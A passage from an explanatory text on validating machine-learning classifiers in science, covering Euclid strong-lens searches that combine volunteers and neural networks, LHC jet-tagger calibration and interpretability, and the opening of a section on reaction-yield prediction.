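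Modelling rejected 59 candidates, only 7 of them grade A. It ruled out about 3 per cent of all grade A candidates and 21 per cent of all grade B candidates. Both figures are minimums, because the software could not fit every candidate. Few candidates have spectra, so the number of real lenses is not yet known.

### How volunteers' votes become a probability

Volunteers vary in skill, so the organisers tested each volunteer with images whose correct classification was known. Roughly one image in ten was a test, drawn from a pool of 4,386 simulated lenses and 7,320 non-lenses, including ring galaxies and mergers. Volunteers learned immediately whether they had been right.

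Each volunteer has two skill values, one for lenses and one for non-lenses. Both follow the same rule:

skill = (1 + number classified correctly) / (2 + number seen).

A newcomer starts at 1/2 on both, so their first vote carries no information. The added 1 and 2 also keep a short lucky run from producing a perfect score. Someone who has correctly marked four out of four simulated lenses gets 5/6. This matters because the median volunteer saw only 12 test images, according to Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2025) in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine E*.

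Bayes' rule then updates the probability that an object is a lens after each vote. If *P* is the probability before a vote of "lens", the new probability is

*P*′ = *aP* / (*aP* + *b*(1 − *P*)),

where *a* is the chance that this volunteer marks a real lens and *b* is the chance that they mark a non-lens. Every object starts at 0.0005, a rough guess at how common lenses are. Take a volunteer who has marked all 8 simulated lenses they saw and correctly left 17 of 18 non-lenses unmarked. Both skills are 0.9, so *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1. If this volunteer marks a new object, its probability becomes

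0.9 × 0.0005 / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.9995) = 0.0045.

The first volunteer's vote multiplies the odds that the object is a lens by nine, but it is still almost certainly not one. If a second, equally skilled volunteer also marks it, the probability rises to 4 per cent. A third raises it to 27 per cent, a fourth to 77 per cent and a fifth to 97 per cent. Rejecting an object takes fewer votes, because the starting probability is already low. If two such volunteers left the object unmarked instead, the probability would fall below 0.001 per cent. The organisers withdrew objects below that level once at least six people had seen them, and kept the others in circulation until 30 people had voted.

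Multiplying the odds, like averaging experts' grades, assumes that mistakes are independent, so a mistake shared by many volunteers counts as overwhelming evidence. The scores show signs of this. Holloway and colleagues found that a threshold of 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ best separated lenses from other objects. That corresponds to odds of nearly 70 million to one, far higher than would be needed if the scores were literal probabilities. The skill values also describe performance on simulated lenses, which may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

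The scores did, however, rank objects well. Of the 497 final candidates, 465 had a score above 0.99. Objects scoring above 0.00001 went to the experts, who gave 26 per cent of them an A or B. Volunteers rejected 8 of the 497 candidates. Most of those eight reached the experts only because a network had ranked them in its top 1,000.

### Comparing the networks on real images

Since experts graded every network's top 1,000 objects, Lines and colleagues could compare the networks directly.

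| Network | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C | Non-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoobot | 122 | 41 | 67 | 770 |
| Four-layer network | 69 | 34 | 46 | 851 |
| OU-100 | 24 | 12 | 22 | 942 |
| IncNet | 8 | 5 | 1 | 986 |
| LensVision | 3 | 4 | 10 | 983 |

A thousand galaxies picked at random would contain about one lens of grade A or B. LensVision's top 1,000 objects contained 7, so even LensVision did better than chance. But all 1,000 had scores above 0.967, on a scale where 1 means a lens, so nobody could have learned from the scores how few would earn an A or B. The organisers used the comparison to decide whose lists the volunteers should search more deeply.

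All five networks trained largely on simulated lenses, because astronomers knew of only about 200 real ones in Euclid images and a network usually needs tens of thousands of examples. The concern, as in the Dark Energy Survey experiment, is that a network may learn peculiarities of the simulations. As evidence, Walmsley and colleagues cite an earlier Euclid trial in which all but one team trained on entirely simulated images. Those teams' networks found simulated lenses easily but did far worse on real images.

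For Q1, the teams painted simulated arcs onto images of real galaxies. Many of these galaxies came from a project described in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B* (Rojas, Collett and colleagues, 2025), in which experts inspected 11,660 mostly massive galaxies. Massive galaxies are the best place to look because the area of sky in which they would lens a source grows with the fourth power of the spread in their stellar speeds. The inspection produced 78 candidates and thousands of galaxies that experts had labelled as ordinary, which were more useful for training. In the first full round, the organisers also mixed 150 simulated lenses and 50 ordinary galaxies into each inspector's roughly 2,100 targets to identify people whose judgements might bias the labels.

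Painting artificial arcs onto real images gives a network real noise, neighbours and foreground galaxies to learn from, but the arcs can carry cues of their own, such as the orientation of the telescope's blur. The mix of examples can also be wrong. Two of the three sets of simulations used only massive galaxies, which gave them too many large Einstein radii. None of the networks trained specifically on lenses whose foreground galaxy is an edge-on disc, and Zoobot ranked the obvious examples low, though still well above random galaxies.

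Zoobot probably did best because most of its training didn't use simulations. It had first learned to describe the shapes of real galaxies from 92 million volunteer classifications, and Lines and colleagues then retrained only its last three layers to find lenses. Replacing random galaxies in the training set with a smaller set of labelled spirals, rings, mergers and other non-lenses improved it, but adding more simulated lenses didn't always help. Its remaining mistakes were mostly chance alignments of galaxies.

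The comparison cannot prove this explanation, because the networks differed in design, size and training data, and the teams had only about a week to prepare them. Training on real lenses cannot explain the ranking either, because LensVision trained on some and came last, while Zoobot's developers kept their real lenses for testing.

### What the networks left out

To find out what the networks had missed, the organisers also gave volunteers 40,000 images drawn at random from all the targets. Volunteers and then experts reviewed these as usual and found 31 lenses, 9 of grade A and 22 of grade B. Walmsley and colleagues estimate from this 0.79 such lenses per thousand targets, with a range of 0.62 to 0.98.

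The rate of 0.79 per thousand includes lenses that the networks found. In *Does Machine Learning Work?*, González, Collett and colleagues (2025) describe the 40,000 objects as ones the networks had not scored highly and the 0.79 as a rate of missed lenses, but both Euclid papers contradict this. The networks had already selected 21 of the 31 lenses. They had missed the other 10, 2 of grade A and 8 of grade B, a rate of 0.25 per thousand objects.

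If the first rate holds for all 1,086,554 targets, they include about 840 lenses of grade A or B. The search found 497 of these, or roughly 60 per cent. The second rate implies that the networks missed about 270, whereas subtracting 497 from 840 gives about 340. This disagreement is unsurprising because each estimate is based on a few dozen objects at most.

Most of the missing lenses are probably grade B. Lines and colleagues improved the estimate using the fact that volunteers had seen all of Zoobot's top 20,000. They calculate that Zoobot alone missed about 45 grade A and 289 grade B lenses. The other networks recovered 26 of those grade A lenses and fewer than 70 of the grade B ones, which leaves about 20 grade A and 220 grade B lenses undiscovered. Modelling rejected at least a fifth of the grade B objects in the catalogue. If it would reject a similar share of the undiscovered ones,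 fewer than 220 of them are real lenses.

All these figures are also too low in another respect, because experts saw a random image only if volunteers had passed it or a network had ranked it very highly, so a lens too faint for volunteers to notice counted as a non-lens. The organisers had also added simulated lenses to images to test which ones people would find. Volunteers and experts could recognise bright arcs even at 0.5 arcseconds, the smallest Einstein radius tested, but both did much worse when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below about 100. Below about 30, experts generally graded the simulated lenses C or X. The 60 per cent is therefore a share of the lenses people would have found if they had looked at every target, and it leaves out lenses they cannot see.

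### Completeness measured on known candidates

Testing a network on a random sample takes a lot of work, because volunteers must look at about 1,300 images for each lens they find. Researchers more often test networks on lenses already reported. González and colleagues did this for three networks that different teams had used to search the Dark Energy Survey. The teams had searched 7.9 million, 18.7 million and 236 million objects. About 750,000 objects appeared in all three searches, and 1,651 of these were listed in a public database of lens candidates, drawn from at least 42 publications. Experts inspected the 1,651 again to decide which were convincing.

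The three networks recovered 31, 52 and 70 per cent of the candidates in which experts had moderate or high confidence. Together they recovered 82 per cent. If the networks had missed candidates independently, all three would have missed 10 per cent of them (0.69 × 0.48 × 0.30). All three actually missed 18 per cent, so candidates that were hard for one network tended to be hard for the others, even though the networks differed in design and training data. The best network first learned from 14 million everyday photographs and also trained on examples of nine types of object, including common lookalikes such as rings and spirals.

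But the 18 per cent includes only lenses that somebody else found. A lens that every search has missed is in no database, so it isn't counted when completeness is measured. Suppose a region contains 1,000 lenses, past searches have together found 600, and a network recovers 420 of those and none of the rest. Its measured completeness is 70 per cent, but it has found only 42 per cent of the lenses in the region. The two figures would match only if the network found unreported lenses as easily as reported ones. That is unlikely, because reported lenses tend to be more conspicuous and many came from searches that used networks trained on similar simulations.

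Using candidates from other surveys, some with deeper or sharper images, makes the test more independent than using a list from one survey. But the test covers only the overlap between the three searches, so it leaves out any lens that a team had already removed when selecting objects by brightness, colour or shape. The percentages therefore describe only the networks, and each search as a whole will have missed more lenses.

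Zoobot's results show how much the choice of test lenses can matter. After Lines and colleagues rescaled the test for the rarity of lenses, Zoobot reached 60 per cent completeness at 20 per cent purity on 97 grade A lenses already known in Euclid images. In the real search, its top 1,000 had a similar purity of 16 per cent but contained only 33 per cent of the 497 candidates. Much of the difference comes from grade B lenses, which the test had left out. The top 1,000 contained 49 per cent of the grade A candidates.

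### Combining scores from different reviewers

Because the networks and volunteers miss different lenses, a combined ranking could be better than any one of theirs. Averaging their scores works badly, since an object scored 0.97 by LensVision is much less likely to be a lens than one scored 0.97 by Zoobot. Holloway and colleagues therefore first calibrated each source, converting each score into the share of objects with that score that turn out to be lenses. They did this with half of the Q1 targets, using the expert grades as the truth, and kept the other half for testing. They assumed only that a higher score never means a lower probability.

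They then combined the calibrated probabilities with Bayes' rule, in much the same way as the volunteers' votes. In terms of odds, the formula is

combined odds = starting odds × (odds₁ / starting odds) × (odds₂ / starting odds) × …

The calibration half contained 249 lenses and 542,965 other objects, so the starting odds that an object is a lens are about 1 to 2,180. Suppose two networks each give an object a calibrated probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Each result raises the starting odds by a factor of about 115. If the networks' errors are independent, the two results together raise the odds to about 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent, which makes the object a strong candidate. Holloway and colleagues found the strongest correlations between networks that shared training data, so the combined probability can be too high.

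An ensemble combined eight networks with the volunteers' scores. At the threshold where it found half of the grade A and B lenses, its purity was 52 ± 2 per cent. At the same completeness, purity was 7.3 per cent for Zoobot alone, 2.1 per cent for the four-layer network and less than 0.4 per cent for each of the other six. Much of the improvement came from the volunteers, since the best combination of networks alone found only 25 per cent of the lenses at a purity of 50 per cent.

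Two features of the test favour the combination that includes volunteers. First, outside the networks' top 1,000 lists, an object could count as a lens only if volunteers had passed it to the experts, so the volunteers' votes helped to define the answers used to test them. Second, the test treated every ungraded object as a non-lens. Holloway and colleagues call their analysis conservative for this reason. This is true for purity, because some objects counted as mistakes may be real lenses, but the test can overstate completeness because it leaves undiscovered lenses out of the total. Half of the 497 known candidates is only about 30 per cent of the 840 lenses that the random sample implies, unless the combination also ranks many of the undiscovered ones highly.

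Calibration requires correct answers, and expert grades are scarce, so Holloway and colleagues tried calibrating the networks against the volunteers' judgements. The resulting combination also beat the individual networks, which suggests that volunteers could replace experts for calibration in larger searches.

### Planning for a survey 30 times larger

Euclid's first main data release, DR1, covers 1,900 square degrees, and in 2025 the Euclid teams expected it in late 2026. Walmsley and colleagues expected it to contain roughly 36 million targets. At the Q1 rate, these would include about 30,000 lenses that people could recognise. But the number of people inspecting images does not grow with the survey. If volunteers again inspected about 100,000 images, they would see less than 0.3 per cent of the targets, compared with more than 10 per cent in Q1.

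The forecasts depend mostly on how many images volunteers and experts can review. With 100,000 images for volunteers and 5,000 for experts, the Q1 networks and the combined ranking would yield about 3,900 candidates of grade A or B. With a million for volunteers and 15,000 for experts, they would yield about 7,600, which is still only a quarter of the lenses that people could recognise.

Walmsley and colleagues proposed several ways to get more from the same effort. Volunteers could take a second look at the best candidates, and organisers could weight experts' grades by measured skill, as they already do for volunteers, so that clear cases need fewer than ten grades. The teams could also retrain the networks on the 900,000 or so human judgements of real Euclid images collected in Q1, which should reduce the dependence on simulations. To find lenses too faint for people to recognise, Walmsley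 and colleagues suggested subtracting the foreground galaxy's light before anyone looks, or running automated lens models during the search. In 60 of the Q1 candidates, the lens model revealed a counter-image that was invisible in the pictures shown to volunteers and experts.

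## How physicists check jet classifiers whose inputs no one can judge by eye

A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a proton collision at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Particle physicists use statistical tests on large samples of jets to check the networks that classify them. They can't check a single jet as astronomers check a candidate lens, by looking at a picture and later taking a spectrum.

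### What a jet tagger decides

A jet starts with one quark or gluon (gluons carry the force that binds quarks together). Neither can travel far alone. The particle radiates more quarks and gluons, and these combine into composite particles called hadrons, which fly off in roughly the same direction. A detector records the tracks of the charged particles and the energy that the particles deposit. A tagger is a classifier that infers the kind of jet from these measurements.

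*Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) describes GN2, the ATLAS experiment's current tagger, which is mainly used to find b-jets. These jets contain a b-hadron, which is a hadron with a bottom quark. B-hadrons live for about 1.5 trillionths of a second and travel a few millimetres or even centimetres before they decay, so some tracks in a b-jet do not point back to the collision. GN2 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has about 2.3 million weights, takes in measurements of the jet and up to 40 tracks, and was trained on roughly 260 million simulated jets.

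The network outputs four probabilities: that the jet is a b-jet (*p*<sub>b</sub>), that it contains a charm quark's hadron but no b-hadron (*p*<sub>c</sub>), that it comes from a tau lepton (*p*<sub>τ</sub>), and that it is a "light" jet, meaning anything else (*p*<sub>u</sub>). ATLAS combines them into one score,

*D* = ln[ *p*<sub>b</sub> / (0.2 *p*<sub>c</sub> + 0.01 *p*<sub>τ</sub> + 0.79 *p*<sub>u</sub>) ].

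If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.09, the score is ln(0.80/0.091), or about 2.2. Analysts accept jets that score above a threshold, such as the one that 70 per cent of simulated b-jets in a standard sample pass. The share of b-jets that pass is the tagger's efficiency, the particle physicist's term for completeness.

A physicist can rarely tell what kind of jet produced a set of tracks by looking at a display of them. Hadron lifetimes vary at random, so if b-hadrons travel 5 millimetres on average, about 10 per cent decay within the first half millimetre (1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>). Charm hadrons also travel a measurable distance, and even light jets can contain displaced tracks, for instance when a particle hits detector material or a photon turns into an electron and a positron. Different kinds of jet can therefore leave the same tracks, and nobody can repeat the collision to find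 out which kind it was.

Labels for individual jets exist only in simulation, where the program records every particle it creates. ATLAS labels a simulated jet as a b-jet if this record contains a sufficiently energetic b-hadron close to the jet's axis. For some taggers, even the simulated label is partly a convention. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) point out in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* that the difference between quark and gluon jets is well defined only in the simplest approximation of the theory. They follow common practice and label each jet by whether the simulated collision produced a quark or a gluon alongside a Z boson.

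### Testing on a different simulation

A network that learns from simulated jets may learn mistakes in the simulation, just as the lens finders trained on simulations could. Event generators, the programs that simulate collisions, have to approximate how quarks and gluons radiate and use simplified models of how hadrons form. Pythia treats the force between quarks as a string that stretches and breaks, while Herwig groups quarks and gluons into clusters that decay. Physicists can train a tagger on jets from one generator and test it on jets from another.

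Barnard, Dawe, Dolan and Rajcic made an early comparison of this kind in *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They studied networks that pick out jets from W bosons, using samples from Pythia, Herwig and a third generator, Sherpa. At a fixed efficiency for W jets, background rejection differed by up to 50 per cent. (Rejection is the number of background jets for each one that wrongly passes.)

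In a recent example, Vent and colleagues trained a network called ParticleNet-Lite to separate quark jets from gluon jets simulated with Pythia. Its AUC was 0.902, meaning it scored a randomly chosen quark jet higher than a randomly chosen gluon jet 90.2 per cent of the time. On jets simulated with Herwig, the same network's AUC was only 0.804.

This drop could mean that the network had learned a quirk of Pythia, or that quark and gluon jets are more alike in Herwig. Training on Herwig as well can separate the two explanations. Vent and colleagues trained small classifiers on compressed versions of the network's internal values. On Pythia jets these classifiers reached 0.901, nearly matching the full network. On Herwig jets the best reached 0.831, so retraining recovered only 0.027 of the 0.098 gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Herwig's jets are harder to tell apart, though a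 full network trained on Herwig from the start might recover more.

GN2 depends much less on the generator. ATLAS kept the tagger fixed and divided its efficiency on jets from other generators by its efficiency on jets from the setup used in training. The table gives the ratios at the 70 per cent threshold for GN2 and its predecessor, DL1d.

| Jets | Herwig, GN2 | Herwig, DL1d | Sherpa, GN2 | Sherpa, DL1d |
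|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-jets | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Charm jets | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.923 |
| Light jets | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.013 | 1.039 |

*Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* concludes that GN2's greater complexity does not make it more dependent on the generator. That is mostly right, but for charm jets in Herwig the change is about 10 per cent for GN2 and 5 per cent for DL1d.

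Agreement between generators is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both Pythia and Herwig are approximations of real collisions. The ATLAS samples all went through the same detector simulation, too, so a mistake there would affect them equally.

### Measuring efficiency in real collisions

To measure how well a tagger performs on real jets, physicists need a sample whose composition they know without using the tagger. Top quarks provide one for b-jets, because a top quark nearly always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) uses collisions from 2022 and 2023 that produced one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. Most of these events come from a pair of top quarks whose W bosons decayed into the electron and the muon.

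The sample still contains many non-b-jets, since one of the two jets may come from extra radiation. ATLAS therefore estimates the sample's composition from the combined mass of a jet and a lepton (here the electron or muon), which does not involve the tagger. This mass is rarely above about 150 GeV when both come from the same top quark. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass and momentum.) Events in which both jet-lepton pairs fall below 175 GeV form the main region, where both jets are b-jets in only about 58 per cent of simulated events. Events with at least one heavier pair form control regions with more non-b-jets. A statistical fit then adjusts 40 numbers that describe the composition and 20 that describe the tagger's efficiency until the predicted counts in 390 categories match the observed ones as closely as possible.

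The result is a set of scale factors,

scale factor = efficiency in data / efficiency in simulation.

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 jets, of which 8,000 are b-jets, and the tagger accepts 5,720. If it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other 2,000 jets, 5,700 of the accepted jets are b-jets and the efficiency is 71.25 per cent. If the simulated efficiency is 75 per cent, the scale factor is 71.25/75, or 0.95. Analysts count each simulated b-jet that passes as 0.95 of a jet. To keep the total number of b-jets the same, they count each one that fails as 1.15 jets, because 28.75 per cent of b-jets fail in the data and 25 per cent fail in the simulation.

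The measured efficiency depends strongly on the sample's composition. If the sample had 7,800 b-jets instead of 8,000, the same 5,720 accepted jets would give an efficiency of 73.1 per cent and a scale factor of 0.97. ATLAS therefore fits the composition and the efficiency together.

ATLAS measured scale factors for GN2 in four ranges of momentum and six ranges of score, and found values between 0.9 and 1.3. The uncertainty is about 1 per cent for high-scoring jets with transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) above 60 GeV. It rises to 25 per cent for the lowest scores and momenta, where few jets are b-jets.

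ATLAS also calibrates the rate at which GN2 misidentifies light jets as b-jets. The measured scale factors are 1.3 to 1.5 over most of the score range, which means GN2 makes this mistake 30 to 50 per cent more often in real collisions than in simulation. Changing the generator altered the rate by at most 4 per cent, although that result comes from a different running period and score range. Comparing generators evidently missed most of the error, perhaps because they were all used with the same detector simulation.

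Physicists use different samples for other kinds of jet. For charm jets, they use W bosons from top quark decays, because some of these bosons decay into a charm quark and a strange quark. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026) measures b-jets and charm jets in events with two top quarks. To get a cleaner sample, the analysis selects events in which the jet from one top quark has a very high GN2 score, then measures the scores of the jet from the other. In *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025), ATLAS sets a threshold that half of the quark jets simulated by Pythia pass, and uses score distributions extracted from data to measure separate scale factors for quark and gluon jets.

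Scale factors correct the number of jets in each score range but not the scores within it. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) presents a finer method that shifts the simulated scores so that their whole distribution matches the data, and tries it on an older tagger. To check the method, the physicists converted the shifts into ordinary scale factors at four thresholds and compared them with the results of the usual fit.

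### What a correct efficiency leaves open

Calibration lets physicists use a tagger that has learned something false, even if they haven't identified the error. If GN2 relied partly on a pattern that exists only in simulated b-jets, fewer real b-jets would pass, and the scale factor would fall below 1. The experiment would lose some b-jets but count the rest correctly.

This holds only for jets like those in the calibration sample, because one scale factor averages over many kinds of jet. Suppose half the b-jets in top-quark events are isolated and half have close neighbours. Their true efficiencies are 80 and 60 per cent respectively, while the simulation gives 84 and 56. Both average 70 per cent, so the scale factor is 1. If another analysis selects b-jets of which 90 per cent have close neighbours, the true efficiency is 62 per cent and the simulated one 58.8 per cent. The correct scale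 factor there is about 1.05, so the calibrated value of 1 is about 5 per cent too low.

ATLAS removes one such difference by treating different momenta separately, but no experiment can divide its jets by every property that might matter. The 2026 measurement also covers b-jets only from 20 to 400 GeV, whereas GN2's training included simulated jets up to 6,000 GeV. Efficiency can change greatly over that range. The threshold that accepts 70 per cent of b-jets in simulated top-quark events accepts only 30 per cent in a simulated sample of jets above 250 GeV. Physicists have to rely on simulation to extend the measured corrections to the most energetic jets.

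### Backgrounds that look like signals

A tagger can also cause trouble by using information that is real and relevant. When a fast-moving W boson decays into two quarks, their sprays of particles often merge into a single jet, whose mass is usually close to the W boson's mass of 80.4 GeV. Ordinary quark and gluon jets have a wide range of masses. *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2021) reports that, on simulated jets, mass alone gave an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.953 for a network that used the whole jet. A network trained to find W jets will therefore almost certainly learn to use mass.

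Physicists often look for a peak in the masses of the selected jets and estimate the background under it from the number of jets at masses on either side. A tagger that has learned to use mass can create a false peak in the background, an effect called mass sculpting. Suppose a sample has 10,000 ordinary jets in every 10 GeV interval and no W jets. The tagger might accept 5 per cent of the ordinary jets near 80 GeV and 0.5 per cent elsewhere. The selected sample would then have 500 jets in the interval around 80 GeV and 50 in each of the others. An analyst who expected about 50 jets around 80 GeV would find an excess of 450, all of it background.

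A held-out test won't show that a tagger relies on jet mass, since using mass improves the score. Physicists can test for this directly by running the tagger on simulated background alone and plotting the share of jets that pass against their mass, at several thresholds. Each line should be flat. They can repeat the test on real jets in a selection where they expect almost no signal, in case the simulation gets the relation between mass and other properties wrong.

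Removing mass from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a network can reconstruct it from the momenta and angles of the particles. For particles *a* and *b* with transverse momenta *p*<sub>a</sub> and *p*<sub>b</sub> and angular separation *θ*<sub>ab</sub>,

mass² ≈ sum over all pairs of *p*<sub>a</sub> *p*<sub>b</sub> *θ*<sub>ab</sub>².

Physicists can choose a different threshold at each mass, so that the same share of background always passes. They can also resample the training jets so that signal and background have the same distribution of masses. GN2's developers did this for momentum and direction, to keep the network from telling the flavours apart by these alone. Even after resampling, the network may use other properties that vary with mass, so physicists still need to check that the share of background that passes is the same at every mass.

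### Matching a network's decisions with known quantities

None of these tests identifies the features a tagger uses. ATLAS made GN2 somewhat easier to interpret by also training it to identify what process produced each track and which tracks started at the same point. When GN2 labels a track as coming from a b-hadron or its decay products, it is right 84 per cent of the time, and it finds 84 per cent of such tracks. Without these two extra tasks, rejection of charm and light jets falls by up to 30 per cent. The network can evidently locate displaced decays, but these results do not prove that its b-jet score depends only on them.

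Faucett and colleagues looked for a small set of known quantities that would lead to the same decisions as a network, rather than trying to interpret the network's weights. Their network classified jets from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with each pixel showing how much momentum arrived at that point. Physicists had already devised six quantities, or observables, for recognising W jets, including mass and several measures of whether a jet has two cores. A small network using only these six reached an AUC of 0.9504, slightly below the picture network's 0.9531.

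To compare two classifiers *f* and *g*, take one W jet *x* and one ordinary jet *x*′. The decision ordering is 1 if

(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)) × (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)) > 0,

which means that both classifiers put the two jets in the same order, and 0 if they put them in opposite orders. The average decision ordering (ADO) is the average over all such pairs. It is 1 when the classifiers always agree and 0.5 when their orderings are unrelated. (Below 0.5, Faucett and colleagues use 1 − ADO, since reversing a score loses no information.) AUC measures how often a classifier orders a pair correctly, while ADO measures how often two classifiers order it the same way, even if both are wrong.

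The ADO between the picture network and the six observables was 0.971, so they disagreed on 2.9 per cent of pairs. Their AUCs show that the picture network was correct on 0.27 per cent more pairs overall. The 2.9 per cent must therefore consist of about 1.6 per cent where the picture network was right and 1.3 per cent where it was wrong, so it was right in only about 55 per cent of the disagreements.

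Faucett and colleagues then searched 7,545 candidate observables for the one that best matched the picture network on the disputed pairs. The winner was

sum of *z*<sub>a</sub>² *z*<sub>b</sub>² *z*<sub>c</sub>² *z*<sub>d</sub>² √(*θ*<sub>ab</sub> *θ*<sub>bc</sub> *θ*<sub>ac</sub> *θ*<sub>ad</sub>),

where *z* is the share of the jet's momentum in one pixel, *θ* is the angle between two pixels, and the sum runs over all choices of four pixels. A term is zero unless *a*, *b* and *c* lie in three different directions, so the quantity measures how far a jet departs from having just two cores. The squares give more weight to energetic particles. With this seventh observable, the small network's AUC rose to 0.9528, which matches the picture network within the uncertainty.

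Yet the ADO stayed at 0.971. The two classifiers now made almost equal numbers of mistakes but still disagreed about as often as before. Faucett and colleagues infer that the seven observables leave out some information the picture network uses. But part of the disagreement may come from the randomness of training. A network with 488 observables had a slightly higher AUC than the picture network and still disagreed with it on 2.2 per cent of pairs. Training the picture network twice from different starting weights and comparing the copies would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

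The search also does not single out one observable. The top-scoring observable had an ADO of 0.6207 on the disputed pairs, and the number of occupied pixels, a rough count of the particles, had 0.6205. Faucett and colleagues suggest that either a closer look at the W jet's two cores or a better description of ordinary jets can improve the classification. The result shows which information is sufficient to close the gap, but the picture network may use something else that is closely related.

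All ten of the best candidates can also change a lot in value when a particle splits in two or emits another of very low energy, so theorists cannot calculate them reliably and generators have to model them. The best candidate without this sensitivity raised the AUC only to 0.9507. The picture network's advantage therefore appears to come from the features of jets that simulation models least reliably. All the jets were simulated with Pythia, so the study cannot establish that the network would have the same advantage on real jets.

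Faucett and colleagues also built a classifier by starting with momentum and mass and adding one observable at a time. At each step, they chose the observable that best matched the picture network on pairs of jets that the classifier and the network still ordered differently. After seven additions, the AUC reached 0.9528. When they instead chose observables that best corrected the remaining mistakes, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Some W jets look just like ordinary jets, so those mistakes included pairs that no classifier could order correctly, and trying to fix them led to worse choices.

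### A formula for a quark–gluon tagger

Vent and colleagues looked inside ParticleNet-Lite, a network that summarises each jet in 64 numbers before scoring it. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations of these numbers that vary most from jet to jet. The first combination alone gave an AUC of 0.879, and the first five gave 0.901, almost matching the full network's 0.902. A second network that compressed the 64 numbers more flexibly needed only three.

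They then looked for observables that rise and fall with each combination. The first combination closely follows the number of particles in the jet, with a correlation of about 0.95, which makes physical sense because gluons radiate more than quarks and produce more particles. The match improved slightly when they added a measure of how varied the particle types are. The second combination follows how momentum spreads out from the jet's axis (about 0.84), and the third follows how evenly the particles share it (about 0.68). They found no clear match for the fourth. The fifth is related to the share of energy that charged particles carry.

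The weaker matches deserve some caution. For the third combination, Vent and colleagues tried various observables and adjusted them to remove any overlap with the first two, so the correlation is partly a result of the search. Even a strong correlation can leave a lot out. For example, particle number alone gives an AUC of about 0.84, well below the 0.879 of the combination it is meant to explain.

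Finally, they used a program that searches for short formulas to approximate a classifier's score. With only the particle number *n* as input, one simple result was

score = tanh(850.9/*n*²),

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. A jet with 20 particles scores 0.97, meaning almost certainly a quark jet, and one with 50 scores 0.33. When the program could choose from seven observables, it produced a longer formula with five of them and an AUC of 0.874.

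The formula's AUC equals that of a small network trained on the same seven observables, whose scores the formula was meant to reproduce. ParticleNet-Lite does better, ordering 9.8 per cent of pairs wrongly, compared with 12.6 per cent for the formula. Repeated searches also gave formulas that looked quite different but performed equally well. Each is a usable classifier that people can read, but none expresses the full network's rule.

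A readable classifier has a practical advantage. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* calls it impractical to correct every input that the simulation gets wrong, so ATLAS calibrates the final score instead. With only five observables, physicists could measure each one in real collisions and correct it. They could also see which ones cause problems when the generator changes. Vent and colleagues point to the number of particles and the measures of how particles share momentum, both of which depend heavily on how a generator forms hadrons.

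On Herwig jets, the formula's AUC was 0.801, the small network's 0.796 and ParticleNet-Lite's 0.804. ParticleNet-Lite's lead over the formula shrank from 0.028 on Pythia jets to 0.003 on Herwig jets, so most of the separation it had gained beyond the known observables disappeared. That separation may have come from a peculiarity of Pythia, or Herwig may leave out a real difference between quark and gluon jets. Only measurements on real jets can determine which explanation is correct.

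## Reaction and drug-binding models tested with the relevant information removed

Physicists can test a tagger on jets from a second simulation, but chemists predicting the outcome of a reaction, or whether a drug molecule binds to a protein, often have only one set of experiments. They can still check whether a model depends on the information that, according to chemistry, should determine the answer. They remove that information or replace it with random numbers, and see whether the score falls.

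Scientists can train a control model without the relevant information, or they can remove the information only from the test inputs of a model trained on complete data. The second method measures how much that model relies on the information, although the score can also drop just because the altered inputs are unlike those the model was trained on.

If a control model scores as well as the full model, the full model's score is no evidence that it has learned the relevant science, though it may have. The information removed from the control may still matter in nature, and the predictions may still be right.

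### Predicting yields on a full grid

A reaction's yield is the amount of product chemists obtain, as a percentage of the most the starting materials could produce. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) predicted yields for the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, in which a palladium catalyst joins a nitrogen atom to a ring of carbon atoms. Drug chemists value this reaction, but it works poorly on molecules that contain isoxazoles, small rings with a nitrogen and an oxygen atom side by side. The researchers added isoxazoles to the mixture as separate molecules and measured how much each one interfered, because building them into the starting materials would have meant making and isolating every possible product.

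A robot ran every combination of 15 starting materials (aryl halides), 4 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and alter its behaviour), 3 bases and 23 isoxazole additives. That makes 4,140 reactions, or 4,608 with controls. The researchers then calculated properties of each compound, such as the charges on its atoms and the frequencies at which it vibrates. This gave 120 numbers, called descriptors, for each reaction.

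The best model was a random forest, not a neural network. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the charge on one of the additive's atoms exceeds a certain value, to place a reaction in a group of similar training reactions, then predicts that group's average yield. A person can read one small tree, but Ahneman and colleagues found the whole forest hard to interpret directly.

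They trained the forest on 70 per cent of the reactions and tested it on the rest. Its root mean square error, a measure of typical error, was 7.8 percentage points of yield, and its R² was 0.92. R² is

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average yield),

so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Together, the two figures imply that always predicting the average would have given an error of about 28 points.

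### Random numbers in place of chemistry

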